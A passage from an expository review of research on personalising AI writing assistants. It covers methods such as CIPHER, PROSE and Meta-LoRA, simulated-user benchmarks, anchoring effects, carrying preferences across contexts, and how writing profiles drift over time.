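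For example, if a user turns a summary of an encyclopedia article into bullet points, the new description might be "brief, bullet points". The assistant would then use bullet points for the next encyclopedia article, but not necessarily for a film review. CIPHER can therefore learn that a user wants different things in different situations.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on PRELUDE, a benchmark in which an assistant summarises documents and writes emails from notes. GPT-4 played the user and had a list of preferences for each type of document. News summaries, for instance, were supposed to be playful stories for young children, and emails about personal problems were supposed to be informal and have no closing. The assistant had access to neither the preferences nor the type of document. GPT-4 edited a draft only if it first judged that the draft did not fit the preferences. The table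 shows how many tokens (words or parts of words) GPT-4 inserted, deleted or replaced across 200 documents, using the best version of each method.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 24,562 |
| Earlier edits as examples in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

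CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Using a single description of the user's preferences for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning at all, probably because instructions that suited one type of document spoiled the others. This shows that ignoring differences between situations can make an assistant's writing worse, but not how large those differences are for real users, since the researchers had built them into the simulated user.

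### PROSE

A user's edits to a draft show only what bothered them enough to change. PROSE, a method introduced in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), instead infers the user's preferences from texts they wrote without seeing a draft.

Suppose a user named Leila runs a print shop. The assistant has two of her emails to customers, both confirming orders, and has inferred from them that she writes short sentences. She now writes a third email, telling a customer that some posters will be late. She opens with the new delivery date, apologises, compares the delay to waiting for a bus, and ends by asking whether Thursday still works.

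PROSE retrieves up to three relevant earlier samples, merges the descriptions stored with them, and writes its own email from the same notes. This draft has short sentences but opens with "I hope you are well". A language model compares it with Leila's email and adds to the description: open with the most important fact, apologise, and compare problems to everyday situations. PROSE uses the new description to write a second draft, which is closer but doesn't end with a question, so the model adds an instruction to end with one. After the third draft, the model makes no further changes and the process stops. In the experiments, it stopped after five rounds at most.

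PROSE then splits the description into components and checks each one against Leila's earlier emails. For each email, a model scores the component from −2 (the email strongly contradicts it) to +2 (the email strongly confirms it). PROSE removes components whose average score is below a threshold (0.5 for GPT-4o).

| Component | First email | Second email | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
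| Write short sentences | +2 | +1 | 1.5 | Kept |
| Open with the most important fact | +2 | +2 | 2 | Kept |
| End with a direct question | +1 | +1 | 1 | Kept |
| Compare problems to everyday situations | 0 | 0 | 0 | Removed |
| Apologise for the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | Removed |

The comparison with the bus occurred only once, so PROSE treats it as peculiar to that email and keeps the assistant from repeating it in others. PROSE removes the apology for the same reason, but Leila may apologise every time something goes wrong, and her earlier emails gave her no occasion to. PROSE would need other emails about problems to tell a one-off from a habit specific to that situation.

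In the real experiments, the check removed components such as "include personal details about characters", which the model had inferred from a single passage. It also made mistakes. For example, it removed "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the simulated user asked many of them. Only the word "sparingly" was wrong, but the check also discarded the correct trait of using rhetorical questions.

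### How well PROSE works

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a benchmark, PLUME, in which GPT-4o played nine users with four preferences each. Each user wrote five texts, either summaries or emails, from scratch instead of editing a draft. GPT-4o also rated how clearly the assistant's texts showed each preference, on a scale from −2 to +2. The percentages below use scores averaged over four language models, with 0% for an assistant given no preferences and 100% for one given the true preferences.

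| Method | Score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER | 0.14 | 40% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| Samples in the prompt | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and samples | 1.49 | 88% |
| True preferences | 1.83 | 100% |

PROSE's reported gain of 33% over CIPHER is the difference between 73% and 40% on this scale. Much of the gain came from better prompts. A version that worked like CIPHER but used PROSE's prompts reached about 61%. Repeated refinement and checking together added the other 12 percentage points, and checking alone added less than two. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that the components removed by the check rarely contradicted the true preferences and had little effect on the text. CIPHER was also at a disadvantage because it was designed to learn from edits, and the researchers had adapted it to learn from complete texts.

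On average, putting samples in the prompt worked better than PROSE. Combining the two worked best, and with GPT-4o the combination scored about 9 percentage points higher than samples alone. Samples seemed better at conveying the form of a text, such as a tweet, while PROSE seemed better at conveying tone, such as sharp criticism. PROSE's descriptions are also about a tenth as long as the samples, and users can read and correct them.

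Sixteen people compared some of the outputs and preferred PROSE with samples to samples alone in 69% of cases, and to CIPHER in 92%. This supports the automatic scores, but the participants judged texts written for simulated users rather than for themselves.

### Preferences and edits in PRELUDE

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found only a weak link in PRELUDE between how well an assistant understands a user's preferences and how much the user has to edit, although better understanding should mean less editing. They gave assistants every possible subset of the true preferences and compared the accuracy of each subset with the amount of editing. The correlation was −0.43 overall and −0.26 for emails, whereas a strong link would produce a correlation near −1.

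One reason is that the number of edits depends heavily on wording. In one example, GPT-4o wrote two haikus about hot dogs from the same instruction, as well as a one-sentence summary. Turning one haiku into the other took 17 edits, while turning it into the sentence took 16. The accuracy measure is also crude. It counts an inferred description as correct if it resembles the right list of preferences more than any other list in the benchmark, so a partly correct description can score as well as a perfect one.

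CIPHER's success with emails is weak evidence that it inferred the user's preferences correctly. The version that reduced editing by 73% matched the right list of preferences only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It may have learned instructions that improve most emails without learning which instructions this user wanted for each type of email.

In PLUME, the new measures of preferences and of text quality correlated at 0.73. That is a clear improvement, but GPT-4o produced both scores and also simulated the user, so some of the agreement may reflect GPT-4o's particular interpretation of terms such as "archaic language".

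### Simulated users never change

The main limitation of both benchmarks is that they assume preferences are stable instead of testing whether they are. The researchers wrote each list of preferences in advance, and a language model followed it unchanged throughout. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can change over time and that people may not be fully aware of them, but neither is true of their simulated user. In PRELUDE, preferences differ by type of document but never change within a type. PLUME treats each type of document as a separate user, so an assistant never has to work out which preferences apply.

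The preferences are also unusually easy to notice, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose them to differ from a language model's normal output. One user wants emails that are "blatantly sarcastic", exaggerated, informal and in the third person. Five texts are enough to reveal such a style, but may not reveal the small differences in function words and punctuation that distinguish most real writers. These users also always write exactly as they want to, whereas real people's samples contain habits they would like to lose.

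Simulated users make it hard to judge how useful PROSE's check is. They follow all four preferences in every text, so the true preferences easily pass. Real people's texts vary more, so the check might prevent more mistakes, but it might also remove more genuine preferences.

### A similar test with people

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried a simplified version of PRELUDE with both simulated and real users. The users received summaries of Wikipedia articles and edited them to suit an assigned audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One version of the assistant learned nothing, and another had the user's last five edits in its prompt. A third, called "rolling preferences", kept a single list of preferences and updated it after each edit. This third version resembles CIPHER but doesn't look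 for similar earlier tasks.

With GPT-4o as the user, both learning methods beat the assistant that learned nothing. They did so after a single edited summary, then improved no further over the remaining articles. With human users, drafts became more similar to the edited versions only with rolling preferences, which eight people had used. The human results come from 30 people who edited ten summaries each. Of 76 people recruited, 64 finished, and Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 of those for finishing in under five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged.

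Even that result may not mean the drafts got better. All eight seem to have mainly cut sentences and rephrased little or nothing. Someone who changes little may be satisfied with the draft or tired of editing. The rolling method also took longer to load and lost more participants, and Gröner and Chiou suspect that those who stayed cared least about the task. They conclude that neither method helped in the human experiment, which contradicts their simulation.

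People's edits may be harder to learn from than GPT-4o's, which Gröner and Chiou found were more extreme and more consistent. GPT-4o's versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. In one case, the assistant correctly noted that the user had shortened a summary a lot, but the note gave no target length and later summaries were no shorter.

How much people edited a draft was also a poor guide to what they thought of it. Participants rated how well each draft suited its audience, and these ratings correlated at only 0.37 with the draft's similarity to the edited version. An assistant that aims to minimise editing may therefore produce drafts that people leave alone but do not particularly like.

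This study shows that success with a simulated user is not a reliable sign of success with people. But it was small and tested simplified methods, so it does not show that CIPHER or PROSE would fail with real users. It also did not test whether an assistant can learn someone's own style, because participants wrote for audiences the researchers had chosen.

### How a draft anchors the user

People who edit a draft tend to keep parts of it that they would not have written themselves, a kind of influence psychologists call anchoring. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give an example in which a simulated user wants a summary about hot dogs for young children. The assistant writes the draft as questions and answers because it has wrongly inferred that the user likes that format. The user simplifies the words and adds "yummy", but keeps the questions. When the same user writes a summary from scratch,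 it contains no questions.

A method that learns from edits can treat a mistake the user left uncorrected as a lasting preference. If the user changes a draft's vocabulary but leaves in its questions, the assistant may infer that the question format was right. Its next draft has questions again, and the user again leaves them in.

Anchoring can also stop an assistant from learning the full extent of a preference. Suppose Leila's own sentences average 12 words, but she will put up with 16 in a draft. The assistant's first draft averages 22, and she shortens the sentences until they average 16. The assistant adopts 16 as its target, and she accepts the next draft unchanged, so it has no reason to go lower. It could have learned from her own emails that she averages 12, but not whether she prefers that to 16.

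Real people also keep some of the draft's style when they edit. In the experiment by Baumler and colleagues, people's edited drafts were closer in style to other participants' edited drafts than to their own unassisted writing. An assistant that treated these edited drafts as samples of the user's style would learn some of its own style.

PROSE avoids the problem by learning only from texts the user wrote alone, and PLUME by removing the editing step. But people use assistants to avoid writing everything themselves, and Gröner and Chiou note that making users write from scratch would probably worsen their experience. A practical compromise might be to learn from texts written before the user had an assistant, though these become less representative as the user's style changes.

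### Do people want their own style?

The largest recent study suggests that people often prefer writing unlike their own, although all these methods assume they want an assistant to write as they do. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from the participant's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time and mostly made minor changes. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

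Convenience probably doesn't explain why participants preferred the AI versions, because they had already written their own paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of AI making their writing clearer at 81, but of AI making their political views seem more extreme at 35. Separate readers found that the AI versions did both. Warning a new group of writers about such effects did not noticeably change how often they edited or preferred the AI text. When the researchers used a model trained to select drafts that exaggerated people's views less, the writers also liked the results less.

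People may therefore want an assistant to improve some features of their writing and preserve others, but may not notice or mind when it changes the features they wanted to preserve. However, a paragraph written for a study about politics is not very personal, and no participant could choose an AI text that imitated their own style.

Participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues wrote more personal texts. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of 81 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 chose to write alone, and 3 chose to use the AI's text unedited. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight than the others to the drafts' lack of originality, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much weight they gave to style.

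In *Who Owns the Text?*, one of two studies that directly compared personalised and generic suggestions, personalised suggestions strengthened people's sense of owning the text but made almost no difference to its quality or to how demanding they found the work. Personalisation seems to help by improving how people feel about a text, which may matter more for a cover letter than for a routine message.

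In *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 19 professional writers try a generic tool and one whose prompt included samples of their own work. Most preferred the personalised tool, and some said it spared them adjusting suggestions to their own voice. But the writers accepted its suggestions about as often as the generic tool's. Some also worried that they would rely on it too much, or that beginners would adopt its suggestions before developing their own style. The writers wanted personalisation to help them grow, which an assistant can't do if it only copies what they already do.

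Asking people what they want may not be enough to learn their preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people choose between situations in which they might want help with a draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no measurable effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the text would take to write. Predictions based on what people said were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their choices. The gap is small, and because the study concerns when people want help, it is only indirect evidence about style.

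There is little evidence on whether people want their own style reproduced. None of these studies let the same people choose between a draft in their own style, an improved version of that style and a generic draft. To find out whether such preferences are stable, researchers would also have to offer the same choice for several kinds of text, and again months later.

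## Whether inferred preferences carry over to other kinds of writing

Suppose a landlord gives an assistant ten sample emails, all asking tenants for late rent. Each is brief and ends with a deadline. The assistant infers that the landlord likes to be brief and to set deadlines. When the landlord later asks it to invite friends to a birthday party, it writes a two-sentence invitation with a Friday deadline for replies.

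A model overfits when it follows the accidents of its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. An assistant overfits to a context when it mistakes a property of the situation or topic for a property of the person. More samples of the same kind make this mistake harder to notice. A deadline in one email about rent might be chance, but deadlines in fifty such emails look like a firm habit. A check like PROSE's, which keeps the traits that a user's other samples confirm, would keep the deadline habit.

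### A condolence letter

A user's ten work emails average 12 words per sentence. The user now needs a condolence letter, and the assistant has no letters of this kind by the user. In this invented example, people in general average 15 words per sentence in work emails and 18 in condolence letters. The assistant could do one of the following:

- Copy the email average and aim for 12 words.
- Ignore the emails and follow the norm for condolence letters, 18 words.
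- Start from that norm and shift it by part of the user's deviation from the email norm, which is 12 − 15 = −3 words.

Copying treats the whole gap between 12 and 18 as personal, although half of it arises because everyone writes shorter sentences in emails. Shifting the norm uses only the personal half:

target = 18 + weight × (12 − 15)

With a weight of 1 the target is 15 words, and with a weight of 0.4 it is 16.8.

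The best weight depends on how consistent people are. The user's deviation in emails combines a person effect, an interaction peculiar to emails, and noise, and of these only the person effect also shapes the letter. The weight with the smallest average squared error across many users is therefore

best weight = P / (P + I + N/n)

Here P is the variance of the person effects, I is the variance of the interactions, N is the variance of single emails around their writer's average, and n is the number of emails. Suppose N is 20, so N/n is 2 for ten emails, and P and I always add up to 8. The last three columns show the typical error (the root mean square, in words per sentence) in predicting how users would write such letters themselves.

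| P | I | Best weight | Target | Error if copying emails | Error if following the norm | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 16.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 17.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Copying the emails is worse than ignoring them in every row, even when people are perfectly consistent, because it carries the email norm into the letter. Applying the full deviation (a weight of 1) can also be worse than ignoring the emails, as in the middle row, where it gives a typical error of 3.2. It beats the letter norm only if the best weight is above 0.5.

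More emails help only up to a point. In the middle row, the best weight rises from 0.14 with one email to 0.4 with ten and 0.49 with a hundred. It can never exceed 0.5, because more emails don't reduce the interaction.

For some features, a person's habits in one situation may deserve little weight in predicting their habits in another. If a feature varies equally between people in both situations, the best weight equals the correlation between people's scores in the two. In the study of 90 students who were recorded in conversation and then typed their thoughts alone, those correlations were 0.08 to 0.18 for emotion words and verbal immediacy. The weight should be higher between two kinds of writing than between conversation and writing. It should also be higher for choices such as "which" or "that" than for features that depend on a text's purpose, so it would be wrong to use one weight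 for a person's whole style.

All of this predicts only what the user would write, which may not be what they want. Someone who writes stiff condolence letters may be asking for help because they want the next one to sound less stiff.

### What happens when the subject changes

Five studies from 2026 test whether preferences inferred in one setting help in another. Only one concerns style, and none follows real people from one kind of writing to another.

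Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, measured how much worse personalisation gets when the subject changes. They trained several methods on conversations about ten subjects, including family, technology and religion, and tested them on five others: politics, music, finance, beauty and food. The conversations come from HiCUPID, a benchmark with simulated users. Each method also received five of the user's conversations about the new subject. They scored each method by its win rate, the percentage of cases in which an automatic evaluator preferred the method's response to a reference response.

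| Method | Familiar subjects | New subjects | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant past conversations in the prompt | 55.9 | 38.3 | 17.6 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 59.3 | 46.9 | 12.4 |
| Model weights trained for each user | 69.3 | 50.5 | 18.8 |
| Model weights trained for groups of users, then for each user | 76.3 | 63.4 | 12.9 |
| Meta-LoRA | 79.4 | 73.2 | 6.2 |

The written profile carried over better than the raw conversations, perhaps because a summary leaves out some details specific to the old subjects. Weights trained for one user carried over worst. Training can fit them to anything the user's conversations have in common, including their subjects.

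Meta-LoRA, the new method, tries to limit this. It builds on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model itself unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. From many users and subjects, it first learns a starting point for these weights. It then adapts them to the user's few conversations about the new subject, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

strength of penalty = (1 + uncertainty) / number of examples

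The uncertainty runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model rates many continuations of the user's examples as plausible. At an uncertainty of 0.5, the strength is 1.5 with one example, 0.3 with five and 0.15 with ten. As with the condolence letter, the assistant stays close to the norm when it has little evidence about the user. But here the examples come from the new subject itself, so collecting more of them solves the problem.

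The full method won 73.2% of comparisons on new subjects. The win rate fell to 68.4% when Wang and colleagues removed the penalty, and to 69.6% when they kept the penalty but made it the same for any number of examples. A single example from the new subject raised the win rate by about 12 points, and with three examples it reached roughly 90% of the win rate with ten.

The results were similar on LaMP-QA, a benchmark built on questions that real people asked. Meta-LoRA's score fell 5.5 points on new subjects, while the best older method's fell 12.8.

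However, the win rate also depends on things other than how well a response fits the person. In another test, where the system had no history for the user, an unpersonalised model won 5.1% of comparisons, the best older method 20.7%, and Meta-LoRA 43.5%. Wang and colleagues credit this to information about the subject that the system draws from related subjects. Such information is useful, like knowing that condolence letters have longer sentences than emails, but it doesn't show whether one person's preferences carry over. Some of the losses in the table may also be due to unfamiliar subjects.

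The preferences are also mostly about content. One simulated user likes bubble tea, history and urban planning, and asks how to relax after a busy day. Meta-LoRA's answer includes a walk through a historic neighbourhood, a history book and a bubble tea. This shows that the system used the user's interests, but not whether it had learned what length of answer the user prefers.

### Preferences that share a cause

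A preference might carry over to a new setting because the same trait or reason applies there. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend who likes new experiences, finds parties draining and avoids small talk. Asked to suggest a Saturday activity, an assistant that searches for related topics might find an earlier mention of a rooftop party and recommend going. Someone who had noticed the friend's introversion would suggest trying something new alone or with a few close friends.

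The study tested this idea with multiple-choice questions about everyday tastes, such as travel and films. The prompt contained preferences from other areas of life, but never one that answered the question directly. These preferences either matched or did not match the relevant Big Five trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism). The questions came from an existing benchmark, PrefEval, and from a new set of 1,200 questions. Random guessing would get 25% of answers right.

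| Preferences in the prompt | PrefEval | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 25.8% |
| Five that reflect various traits | 67.5% | 29.3% |
| Five that reflect the relevant trait | 82.5% | 63.0% |
| Five that reflect the relevant trait, and two mismatched ones | 72.9% | 61.8% |

Preferences that shared a trait with the question helped a great deal. Adding two mismatched ones lowered accuracy by almost 10 points on PrefEval but only about 1 point on the new questions. A wholly mixed set was still better than no preferences on average, but it did harm in some cases. On the new questions about highly extraverted users, accuracy fell from 27.5% (11 of 40) with no preferences to 2.5% (1 of 40) with mixed ones.

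Strong models were nearly perfect when the prompt contained the right preferences (Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99%), so the hard part was finding those preferences. With a smaller model, accuracy was 30% using an ordinary search for similar text and 43% using a search trained to match personality traits. In one test, raising the number of mixed preferences from 5 to 25 lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 59.5%.

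These results show what a model can do if tastes follow personality, which the design largely assumes. The five preferences in each prompt are synthetic, not a set that any real person held, and Zhao and colleagues wrote the new questions so that the right answer would fit a given trait. As a check, 15 people reviewed questions matched to their own dominant trait and approved of the intended answer 91% of the time. This is some evidence that the links between traits and tastes are realistic, but it doesn't show how often a real person's tastes in one area predict their tastes in another.

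*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences linked by shared reasons instead of shared traits. Each of its 100 simulated users has ten original preferences and three "generalized" ones that follow from them. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. The conversation history conveyed only the original preferences, and only through experiences the user mentioned over several sessions. Seven models then answered open questions, and another model rated whether the answers recognised the preference, followed it and were useful.

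All seven models did worse on the generalized preferences than on the original ones, partly because they did not apply the preferences without a reminder. When the prompt reminded them to recall the user's preferences, five scored higher on the generalized preferences than they had on the original ones without the reminder. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but stayed below their own no-reminder scores on the original ones. Most of the seven date from 2025 or before, so newer models may need less prompting.

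A model that fails to generalize a preference is not always wrong. Guo and colleagues checked that each generalized preference could reasonably be inferred, but someone might buy gentle cosmetics because of sensitive skin and still clean the bathroom with bleach. Every question in the test also had a preference that applied to it, so a model that applied preferences everywhere would do well. The test therefore could not detect when a model applied a preference where it should not have.

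A writing preference may carry over to another kind of writing if the reason for it also applies there. If a user writes emails in short sentences to save busy colleagues time, that reason also applies to a report but hardly to a condolence letter. If the reason is a dislike of ornate prose, it applies to all three. An assistant that records only "short sentences" can't tell these cases apart, and the emails alone may not reveal the reason.

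### Profiles that move between applications

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, argue that a profile written in ordinary language should work for any model and any task, unlike a list of numbers that only one system can use. They trained one model to summarise a person's past choices in words, and a second model used the summary to predict further choices. In one test, the second model used summaries of choices between responses to forum posts to predict which news articles people would click on. Another test did the reverse, using summaries of news clicks to predict choices between responses. Each prediction was between two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

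When people's histories were about responses and the test was about news, the summaries led to correct predictions 74.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for summaries by a similar model without the special training. A system trained to predict choices directly from people's histories scored 49.9%, down from 82% when both the history and the test were about news. In the other direction, from news histories to choices of responses, the best summaries reached only 51.1%. Liu and colleagues explain that news clicks reveal too little about a person to predict such choices.

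The source and target in this test were different people, however. No one appeared in both collections, so Liu and colleagues matched 1,000 pairs of people with similar histories and used each person's summary to predict the other's choices. The success in one direction shows that a summary can predict the choices of a stranger with similar interests. The score in that direction was slightly higher than the 71.4% that the same method achieved when it predicted news clicks from people's own clicks. The two sets of test cases differ, but the result suggests that shared topics, such as an interest in US politics, explain much of the success. The news clicks are real, but neither set of choices concerns writing style.

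### From the style of a prompt to the style of a response

*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) does test style. Its simulated users differ in how they write prompts (e.g. enthusiastically or drily) and in the responses they want (e.g. persuasive or not). The assistant has to infer the kind of response a user wants from that user's prompts, in most experiments from only two.

A random table links the users' habits to their preferences. The assistant cannot see the table, and each run of the experiment uses a new one, so enthusiastic users may want persuasive responses in one run and responses that avoid persuasion in the next. The assistant can therefore succeed only by learning the link from other users' ratings, since neither stereotypes about what enthusiastic people like nor copying the user's enthusiasm will help.

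The random table also corrects for bias in the language model that scores the responses. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata show why this is needed. They gave an assistant no information about the user but told it to act as if it knew the user well. A model judging personalisation rated its responses at 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary ones. In APM, suppose that the judge gives every elaborate response 2 extra points. Users are equally likely to want elaborate responses, in which case the bias adds 2 to the assistant's score, or the opposite, in which case it subtracts 2. The bias cancels out on average, so an assistant that ignores the user should win exactly half of its decided comparisons.

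The best method tested uses a classifier to predict the user's strongest preference and adds a matching instruction to the prompt. With ratings from 4,000 other users and the stronger of two language models, its responses beat unpersonalised ones in about 64% of decided comparisons, compared with 74% when the prompt contained the user's true preference. The classifier's success rate rose from 60% with one prompt by the user to 69% with four. Methods that found similar users and imitated what they liked won only about 54% of comparisons, and did no better than chance with the weaker model.

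A person's style can thus reveal preferences that do not resemble it, provided that people with the same habit want the same thing. APM guarantees this within each run, but whether it is true of real people remains an open question that cannot be resolved using the random tables. Spohn and colleagues also tested their methods on the same kind of conversation that supplied the history, so a preference inferred from chats might not apply to letters.

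### One profile or several

The simplest way for developers to store what they learn about a user is in one global profile. It is short, draws on all of the user's samples, and works for kinds of text the user has never written. If it is written in ordinary language, the user can also correct it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model's summary called gun control one of a reader's central interests, although the reader had rejected a long post about it. The reader could have deleted that line in seconds.

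The main argument against a global profile is that it applies any mistaken or out-of-place preference to every text, which is probably why the single description in PRELUDE made summaries worse. Style instructions can even lower accuracy on tasks where style hardly matters. When Spohn and colleagues gave their classifier's instructions to the stronger model, its accuracy fell from 93% to 79% on a test of age bias and from 81% to about 71% on a test of common misconceptions.

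A global profile would be safer if it described the user relative to other people. For example, an assistant writing a condolence letter could sensibly follow "uses slightly shorter sentences than most people in the same situation" but not "uses 12 words per sentence." The assistant would need to know what is normal for each kind of text. Language models were trained on many letters and emails, so they may be able to estimate this fairly well, but none of the five studies tests profiles of this kind.

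The opposite choice is to keep a separate profile for each context. Separate profiles can capture habits a person has in only one situation, and they do not carry the conventions of emails into letters. Most authors in Yadav and colleagues' study needed only two to four clusters, so a few profiles may be enough. CIPHER also worked better with separate descriptions than with a single one, but its simulated user was designed to want different things for each type of document.

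Each separate profile has less evidence to draw on and has to be kept up to date. If the user with the short emails had also written condolence letters, the assistant could copy the average length of those letters. In the middle row of the table, assuming letters vary as much as emails do, the assistant would need four letters before copying their average became more accurate than shifting the norm based on ten emails, and most people write few condolence letters. It is also hard to say where one context ends. Among the Aston students, emails about a personal problem differed from emails about coursework, and a profile for "emails" would average the two.

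A general profile with exceptions for particular contexts avoids some of these problems. The assistant starts from the general profile and adjusts it as it sees more of the user's writing in a given context. For the condolence letter, it would start at 16.8 words per sentence. If it then received one earlier letter by the user that averaged 24, the best estimate, using the same figures as before, would rise only to 18.5, because a single letter may be unusual. With ten letters that averaged 24, it would rise to 22.3.

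The experiments with Meta-LoRA offer some support for this design. On new subjects, a written profile of the user won 59.3% of comparisons. Adding information about the subject raised this to 63.4%, and adapting to the user's own examples, with the penalty, raised it to 73.2%. The system drew the information about the subject from related subjects, using a description of the new one and the user's example questions, but not the responses to them. This information therefore corresponds roughly to the norm for condolence letters, while the adaptation, which did use the responses, is closer to a personal exception. These results concern tastes, mostly those of simulated users, and do not show how many exceptions people have in their writing. The design is also harder to get right, because an assistant that creates exceptions too readily mistakes noise for a special habit, and one that creates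 them too slowly behaves like a global profile.

Finally, the assistant can ask users directly what they prefer, with a question such as "Should this sound like your emails, or more formal?", whereas writing samples show only habits. Asking also works for a new user or a new kind of text. The only evidence in these studies comes from Wang and colleagues' test on users without a history, in which a method that asks about preferences before answering won 15.4% of comparisons. That is three times the rate of the unpersonalised model but below the 19.9% and 20.7% of two methods that do not depend on asking. The test concerned general tastes, so it provides little evidence about questions on length or tone.

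Questions take time, and people do not always predict their choices well, as the study of when people want writing help found. Showing the user two short openings for the letter, one closer to the emails and one closer to the norm, might work better than asking an abstract question. This seems most worthwhile when a text matters and the user has written nothing like it before. Nine previous emails to the same tenant are probably enough to guide the tenth.

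## How fast a user's writing profile goes out of date

Nine earlier emails to the same tenant are more useful for writing the tenth if they are recent. The studies of novelists and fan-fiction writers measured drift by how hard it becomes to recognise an author, but developers of an assistant need to know how much less an old sample helps than a recent one when writing the next text. Two 2026 studies give figures for product reviews and research paper abstracts, and each proposes a way to keep a profile current.

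### Change over five periods

In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied researchers with more than 500 abstracts and Amazon reviewers with more than 300 reviews. They divided each person's texts into five consecutive periods and compared the first period with the second and with the last. Their baseline was the random variation within each person's texts, since any two batches differ somewhat by chance.

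To compare word use, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose someone picks the first or the last period by tossing a coin, draws one word from it at random, and shows it to you. The divergence is how much information the word gives you, on average, about which period it came from. In bits, it is 0 if the person used every word equally often in both periods and 1 if the periods have no words in common. The formula compares each word's share of the text in one period (p) and in the other (q) with the average of the two (m):

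divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q/m)

If a writer used only two function words, "the" and "of", and their ratio shifted from 60/40 to 50/50, the divergence would be about 0.007. If a researcher replaced a third of their keyword use with new keywords and kept the rest the same, the divergence would be 0.33.

| Texts and feature | Random baseline | First to second period | First to last period | First to last, as a multiple of the baseline |
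|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, meaning | 0.039 | 0.104 | 0.278 | 7.13 |
| Abstracts, topic (keywords) | 0.182 | 0.254 | 0.338 | 1.86 |
| Abstracts, vocabulary (word pairs) | 0.087 | 0.136 | 0.178 | 2.04 |
| Abstracts, function words | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 2.79 |
| Reviews, meaning | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.158 | 4.11 |
| Reviews, vocabulary (word pairs) | 0.072 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 2.42 |
| Reviews, function words | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 4.33 |

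The figures for meaning are distances between average embeddings, and Kim and Kim calculated the multiples before rounding.

Function words drifted far less than topic in absolute terms (0.007 compared with 0.338), but more relative to the baseline. Topic wasn't measured separately in reviews, but of the features that were, function words drifted the most relative to the baseline.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The absolute changes make topic look less stable, because people use the same few function words in everything they write, while keywords are numerous and mostly rare. The multiples make topic look more stable, because keyword divergence starts at 0.182 and cannot exceed 1, so it could grow at most 5.5 times, while function-word divergence could in principle grow 500 times. It would be better to compare the changes with how much people differ from one another, as the stability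 score does, but Kim and Kim measured only change within each person. If the function words of two typical researchers diverged by 0.05, a drift of 0.007 would hardly matter for telling them apart, but it would matter a lot if they diverged by 0.01.

Some of these differences may not reflect a change in preference. Researchers with more than 500 papers have probably left many abstracts to co-authors, so a new co-author could change the function words. The periods are parts of each person's history rather than fixed spans of time, so the figures don't give a yearly rate of change.

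### How well old texts predict new ones

Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, tested more directly how useful old texts are. They put a batch of up to eight texts in a language model's prompt and measured how well the model predicted the wording of a user's later texts. They used cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the actual words a higher probability. The user's recent texts improved prediction more than a stranger's texts did, and the last two columns below, calculated from their results, show how much of that advantage each batch keeps.

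| Texts in the prompt | Reviews | Abstracts | Advantage kept, reviews | Advantage kept, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's most recent | 2.4512 | 1.9931 | 100% | 100% |
| User's earlier texts, chosen at random | 2.4742 | 2.0406 | 74% | 27% |
| User's oldest | 2.4967 | 2.0536 | 48% | 7% |
| Another user's | 2.5390 | 2.0584 | 0% | 0% |
| None | 2.5227 | 2.0464 | – | – |

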